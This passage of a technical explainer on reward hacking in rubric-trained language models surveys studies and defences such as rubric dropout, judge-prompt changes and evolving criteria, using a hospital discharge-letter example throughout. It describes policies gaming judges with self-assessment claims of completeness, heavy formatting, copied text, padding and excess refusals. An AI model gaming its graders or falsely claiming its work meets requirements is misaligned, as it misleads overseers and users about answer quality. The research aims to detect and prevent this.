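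*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports that the untrained policy ended 10 of 541 answers with a summary or self-assessment. After training with one rubric-based reward, it did so in 133, and 56 of those claimed to have met the requirements. Policies trained with other rewards did so in 15 to 23 answers, so the habit depends on the reward and isn't inevitable when training on rubrics. These endings also caused failures. The policy trained with the first reward broke 63% of the requirements about capital letters, but many of its answers passed when the test ignored bold and italic markers and the first or last line.

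A policy can also exploit a judge through formatting. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes a policy that learned to get high scores from GPT-4o by using headings, bullet points and bold type. On one set of questions, 59% of its answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented section of "key context". The author had GPT-4o add similar formatting to existing answers without changing their content, then judged them again. The author attributes the inflated scores to the format.

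Habits like these are dangerous because they work on any prompt. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that hacks tied to a form of answer carry over to new questions, while those tied to a particular answer stay within the training set. If the judge wrongly accepts a dose for one patient, the policy gains little beyond that note. But if it accepts "This letter covers everything in your doctor's note" as proof that the letter is complete, the policy can learn to add that sentence to every letter.

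*AdvancedIF* addressed this by adding criteria that penalise known tricks. The hospital could deduct 4 points from any letter that comments on its own accuracy or completeness. But the size of the penalty matters, as it did with invented doses. A sentence that earns false credit for the medicines (5 points), timing (3) and warning signs (3) gains 11 points and loses 4, so the policy would still learn to write it. Such a criterion also covers only the tricks the developers have thought of, and Yang and colleagues point out that somebody has to write it.

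A stricter option is to withhold the whole reward. *MEMENTO* (2026), which describes an agent for working with long texts, reports frequent hacking of the judge in early runs. The training process now screens each answer for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length, using simple rules and a separate call to a judge. An answer that fails the screen earns none of the other rewards. Evaluation uses a larger judge than training does, so any remaining tricks are less likely to inflate the reported results.

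Changing the judge prompt more directly addresses the cause, which is that the judge accepts the claim. The stricter prompt in *OPD Before RL*, like the hospital's, gives no credit for such claims and requires a quotation. The researchers used it only to regrade existing answers, so their results don't show whether training with it would have prevented the habit. For the hospital, the simplest defence may be a program that deletes sentences about the letter itself before the judge reads it. Those sentences would then earn no credit, and letters containing them wouldn't be penalised.

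### Penalties that move the problem elsewhere

Penalizing one shortcut can push the policy towards another. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found this in models that answer questions from retrieved passages. The models were rewarded for faithfulness, meaning that the passages support what the answer states. The easiest way to earn this reward is to copy sentences from the passages, since a copied sentence always has support.

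The researchers tried two common defences. A KL penalty kept copying at the untrained model's level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. A penalty for copying made the model refuse to answer most questions. In both cases, the model still had an easy way to avoid unsupported statements.

The study's own method gives credit to a sentence only if it isn't copied, adds something to the question and has support in the passages. It also changes GRPO so that an empty sentence no longer benefits from the good sentences around it. Two judge models that compared whole answers rated this policy about equal to the untrained model, so the study's best defence prevented harm but didn't clearly improve the answers. The judges rated none of the policies trained in other ways above the untrained model, although all of those had higher rewards.

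The hospital faces nearly the same problem, because a copied discharge note scored 0.85 under its revised rubric. If the developers add a penalty for copying, they need to check whether the letters become shorter or start telling patients to "ask your doctor" about things the note covers. The criteria for medicines and warning signs partly protect against this, because a letter that omits that information loses points.

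### Leaving out criteria at random

A shortcut raises the reward most reliably when the same criteria count at every training step. Many *RubricHub* criteria are general, such as "well-organized", and recur across prompts. A policy can satisfy that criterion wherever it appears by opening every answer with a neat bulleted list, whatever the list contains. Late in Yang and colleagues' training runs, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

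One remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step, but keeps at least three. It removes the same criteria for every answer in a group, because GRPO could not compare the answers otherwise. Testing uses the full rubric. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

On average, dropout shrinks every answer's lead by the same proportion, which makes no difference once GRPO has divided by the standard deviation. But dropout adds more noise to a lead that depends on one criterion than to an equal lead spread over several. Suppose two letters are both 5 points ahead of their group, one through a single 5-point criterion and the other through five 1-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 2.5 points, but the standard deviation is 2.5 points for the first letter and about 1.1 for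 the second. Training therefore makes steadier progress towards letters that are better in many ways. Yang and colleagues present this as the intuition behind the method, not as a proven explanation.

They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows the average score from the reference judge between steps 400 and 600, when hacking was well under way.

| Subject and policy size | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
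|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Most dropout runs did better than the ordinary run. For the largest science policy, dropout reduced the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the reference judge rejected from 37.3% to 29.5%. But too much dropout does harm. With 60% dropout, the largest medical policy scored half a point less than with none. POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group, scored lower still, at 27.0, perhaps because it concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

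Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and leaving out each group as a unit. This improved the reference score further in both subjects and at every size.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The largest science policy lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 at a 30% dropout rate and 16.4 at a 50% rate. Stopping at the right time helped more than dropout. Without dropout, that policy peaked at 67.5, about 10 points above the late average of the best dropout run. The peaks were similar with and without dropout. Developers who can run a reference judge should therefore prioritize keeping the best checkpoint, and use dropout as protection in case they stop too late.

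Dropout disrupts shortcuts that satisfy a single criterion, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a sentence of self-praise that sways the judge on every criterion. The resulting scores look the same as those for a letter that is better in every way.

It also fits the hospital's rubric poorly. Yang and colleagues trained with rubrics that typically have dozens of criteria, while the hospital's has six, all of which matter to the nurse. At a drop rate of 50%, the penalty for an invented dose would be missing from half of the updates. The developers could exempt that penalty from being dropped, but with so few criteria they would probably gain more from correcting the judge's errors on each one.

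## When the rubric is applied correctly and the answers still get worse

If the rubric leaves out something the intended user cares about, a policy can earn a higher reward by meeting more criteria while its answers get worse, even if the judge grades every criterion correctly.

### The same answers with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this in the medical policy they had trained with their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They had the three frontier models from their reference panel compare its answers to 500 prompts with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when judging without it.

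The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The last column gives the same policy's change on HealthBench prompts. (The researchers calculated the changes before rounding.)

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
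| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

A stronger training judge reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

No person compared the answers, and the judge models preferred the original model partly because of their instructions. They were told to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one. The correctness scale was also based on the number of errors, so a longer answer got a lower rating even if the same share of its statements was wrong.

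### Presence and absence criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused the decline by rewarding what an answer contains and rarely penalising its faults. They had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight, and absence criteria, which it meets by avoiding something, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. The share of these criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

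The imbalance is hard to avoid because it is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could go wrong. The nurse can take a minute to name the four things a discharge letter must contain, but a letter can mislead a patient in countless ways, many of which nobody will think of until they appear in a letter.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The researchers compared each prompt with itself at eight points in training, because answers to difficult prompts tend to meet fewer criteria and contain more errors. The share of presence criteria met correlated with length (0.53) and with the number of false claims (0.20), but almost not at all with the proportion of claims that were false. This fits the idea that answers contained more errors because they made more claims. It doesn't prove that a more balanced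 rubric would have prevented the errors, because the researchers didn't train a policy with one.

The HealthBench results don't settle the question either. Absence criteria make up 22.5% of that benchmark's weight, and the two ways of judging disagreed less often on it. But the judges without a rubric also found a smaller decline, which HealthBench's criteria can't explain because neither the training nor those judges' ratings used them.

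### How padding earns points

Suppose a discharge note tells the patient to seek help for a fever, a swollen calf or breathlessness. Under the hospital's revised rubric, a letter can earn 5 points for medicines, 3 for timing, 3 for warning signs and 2 for follow-up. Letter A is short and correct but leaves out breathlessness, so it earns 10 of 13 points, or 0.77. Letter B adds twenty sentences of general health advice. It earns all 13 points because one of those sentences mentions breathlessness, even though another says the patient can drive again after a week, which isn't in the note.

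The judge applied the rubric correctly, since letter B gives all three symptoms and no criterion covers driving. However, the nurse could send letter A after adding one word but would have to check letter B line by line.

Padding also raises the score on average. Suppose each general sentence has a 5% chance of supplying the missing symptom and a 3% chance of being wrong for this patient. Twenty sentences then supply the symptom 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), adding 1.9 points on average. They contain at least one error 46% of the time, but the rubric deducts points only if an error is an invented dose.

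### A competing explanation, and judges that disagree

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal in medicine but attributes it to the weighted sum, in which points from easy criteria can make up for missing an important one. In one example, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", and the trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered part of the loss, as described earlier. The two explanations are compatible, because a sum adds points for every extra item, and if the rubric has few penalties, nothing is subtracted for the clutter.

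The same study shows how far judges without a rubric can differ. Two judge models compared the untrained and trained policies' answers in four subjects. The table gives the share of decided pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained policy's answer.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
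| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges reached opposite conclusions about the same answers. DeepSeek apparently gave more weight to completeness than to length. When it judged redundancy separately, it passed at most 1% of the trained answers it had preferred, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. A judge's verdict without a rubric therefore depends on how that model weighs one quality against another, and the hospital should choose a judge for such verdicts by comparing its preferences with the nurse's.

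Rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. For writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained policy, and the researchers couldn't explain why writing was different.

### The creature metaphors in OpenAI's models

A reward can also favour a feature that looks harmless in any one answer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

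The metaphors became much more common with GPT-5.4. They were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to use playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. (The account doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage.)

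During training, this reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI describes a loop that can spread such a tic. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain the tic. The model then produces the tic more often, and developers reuse some of its answers as fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and the investigators found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too.

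The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed this when they tested the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress the words.

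Some of the checks described earlier could have revealed the preference before training. Counting words in the highest-scoring answers might have worked if enough of them mentioned creatures. Codex's comparison could also have used outputs from before training. A more sensitive test is to insert a creature metaphor into ordinary answers and score them again, though someone has to think of testing for creatures first. A pilot run could have shown the words becoming more common if someone had counted them.

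Comparing the judge's grades with human labels would probably not have exposed the habit, because a reader has no reason to reject an answer for one charming mention of a goblin. Testing the judge on deliberately bad answers wouldn't have helped either. And no test of the reward alone could have shown that the habit would spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions. To detect that spread, developers have to track the trained model's answers outside the rewarded style and search them for tics before reusing them as training data. If the hospital rewarded a playful tone in letters to children, it would also need to check its letters to adults.

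OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward was a written rubric. The case is good evidence that a narrow reward can have wide effects, but it can't show whether rubrics are more or less prone to this than other rewards.

### How a fixed rubric goes stale

Even a rubric that suits the untrained policy becomes less useful as the policy changes. *EvoRubrics* (2026) explains that criteria may be too strict early in training, when almost every answer fails them, and too easy later, when almost every answer passes. If each of eight letters has a probability p of meeting a yes/no criterion, the chance that the criterion separates them, as GRPO requires, is

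chance = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The chance is 34% when 5% of letters meet the criterion and 98% when 60% do, but it falls to 15% when 98% do. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports the same problem for whole rewards, which become nearly identical within some groups as the policy improves.

*RARE* (2026) tracked this in a policy that writes scripts. As training went on, more and more of the original criteria gave full credit to all eight scripts in a group at least once. *RARE* then continued training from saved checkpoints with either the original or a revised rubric. The revised rubric was ahead by 0.12 points after five steps and 0.79 after twenty. The gain is small, but twenty steps is a short training run.

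A rubric also goes stale when the policy develops new faults. The hospital's developers wrote their rubric after reading the untrained policy's letters, which may have contained no advice about driving. If so, the rubric wouldn't penalize a policy that starts adding such advice halfway through training.

### Adding criteria during training

Several methods therefore let a model write new criteria while the policy trains. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) introduced one called OnlineRubrics. For each prompt, it pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control, either the original model or the policy from the previous step. A separate model, o3-mini, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written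 rubric and scores the answers with the combined list.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and tested it on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a similar benchmark with a version that corrects for the advantage of longer answers.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
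| Human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Human-written and a fixed universal set | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Human-written and new ones from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Training on the fixed human-written criteria raised the ordinary AlpacaEval score by 16 points but did not change the length-corrected score. Longer answers could account for the whole gain, as one would expect from criteria that mostly reward an answer for including something. OnlineRubrics added up to 8.6 points to the ordinary score and up to 3.5 to the corrected one, so some of its advantage probably also comes from length. Even so, it beat the fixed universal criteria on all three measures. Some of the new criteria discouraged padding, including one that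 required the answer to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to add criteria. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric lacks. The update then differs from the ideal one by at most

√(E‖∇ log π‖²) × (total absolute weight of the missing criteria)

where ∇ log π measures how the probability of an answer responds to a change in the policy. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. But the result assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there with the right weight, and a model that invents criteria during training may get either wrong.

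Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used changing criteria to train an agent with 8 billion parameters that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations. The method works as follows:

1. Before training, a model searches the web for each question and writes a set of criteria that stays in force throughout.
2. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's answers and the sources they found. It proposes positive criteria for useful new information and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying sources word for word.
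3. GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers, and the scores update the policy.
4. The method discards any new criterion on which all the answers scored the same. It ranks the rest by standard deviation and keeps only the top ones.

Removing the changing criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the agent's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so the changing criteria seem to account for only a modest part of the improvement. The method doesn't need a strong outside model. Training for 1,000 steps added 4.4 points when Qwen3-8B, the model the agent started from, was both judge and criterion writer, compared with 5.7 points when GPT models filled those roles.

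Not every study finds much benefit from updating the rubric. In *EvoRubric* (2026), criteria that an outside model kept updating gave an average score of 53.19, against 52.90 for a fixed rubric. In a second comparison, the scores were 59.07 with updates and 59.05 without.

### The risk of a moving target

If the rubric changes, the reward no longer shows whether the policy is improving. Suppose the hospital's letters average 0.90 at step 50, and the developers then add a 3-point criterion that half the letters fail. The letters would average 0.50 on that criterion, which could pull down the total even if every letter had improved. Chen and colleagues warn that continuous changes to the rubric make different checkpoints hard to compare. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training reward didn't always do best on outside benchmarks, although reward and benchmark scores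 usually rose together within a run. They suspect a mismatch between the training criteria and the benchmarks, including differences between the judges.

New criteria can also fit the current policy's quirks instead of the user's needs. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping broad requirements such as factuality and safety fixed while letting detailed criteria change, but they add that nobody has a principled way to decide which criteria should be fixed. *DR Tulu* uses a selection rule that favours criteria on which scores vary most, so it can drop an important criterion that answers rarely fail. A yes/no criterion that half the letters meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that a single letter in eight fails has 0.33. The rule would therefore rank the invented-dose penalty low and discard it after any group without an invented dose, so the hospital would have to make that penalty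 permanent.

The hospital can also update its rubric in stages. The developers could pause training every 50 steps and show the nurse pairs of letters for the same note, one from the current policy and one from the last pause. They would put any resulting new criterion through the same checks on labelled letters as the original ones. To measure progress, they would score every saved checkpoint with one rubric that stays fixed.

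### Other remedies

Few experiments isolate the effect of adding absence criteria, the obvious remedy for an imbalance. In *RubricHub*, adding penalties lowered the HealthBench score, but HealthBench mostly rewards presence, so it may not register much of what penalties improve. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives more encouraging evidence. Adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised the policy's score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.2. This criterion had a large weight, between a fifth and a half of the others' combined weight, and the judge applied it poorly. In a sample of "not met" verdicts on the untrained model's answers, a stronger judge considered 52% unwarranted. The same study also reweighted the existing criteria, which didn't help (25.3), but this turned only 2.6% of them into penalties.

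The hospital has an advantage here because nearly everything in a letter should come from the note. A single penalty for medical advice that isn't in the note, except for a few standard sentences the nurse has approved, covers driving advice and many faults nobody has thought of. A 4-point penalty would outweigh the 3 points letter B gained from padding. If the judge noticed the extra advice only half the time, the average loss would be 2 points, barely more than the average gain of 1.9. The penalty is also the same for one unsupported sentence as for twenty, so it works best with a length limit.

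Length limits alone seem to do little to improve the choice of content. Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter but raised the score on the physicians' criteria only from 26.0 to 27.1. The limit was still loose, since the answers remained more than twice as long as the untrained model's. A limit based on the length of letters the nurse has signed would leave less room for padding, but the policy could still use the remaining space for whatever earns points most easily.

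An overall judgment can account for faults that no criterion names, but it works poorly as the only reward. When Rezaei and colleagues trained on a model's overall ratings without a rubric, the length-corrected AlpacaEval score fell to 26.9%, below the untrained model's. One overall score based on the whole rubric recovered part of the loss in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, as described earlier. With the added criterion about scope, the result on the physicians' criteria reached 44.1, still below the untrained model's 54.1.

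Fine-tuning a model without reinforcement learning, on answers that each scored highest of six on the rubric, raised the score to 66.3. The same kind of criteria therefore helped to select good examples, even though they did harm when summed as a reward. The fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, but the hospital only needs letters, so fine-tuning on letters that the nurse has corrected and signed may be worth trying first.

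If the hospital does use reinforcement learning, the overall judgment is probably more useful if it is kept out of the reward, so the policy can't learn to exploit it. At every pause, the nurse could compare 50 of the current letters with the untrained model's letters for the same notes, without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote which letter. If the nurse increasingly prefers the old letters while the rubric score rises, the developers should stop training and look for faults in the new letters that the rubric doesn't penalise.
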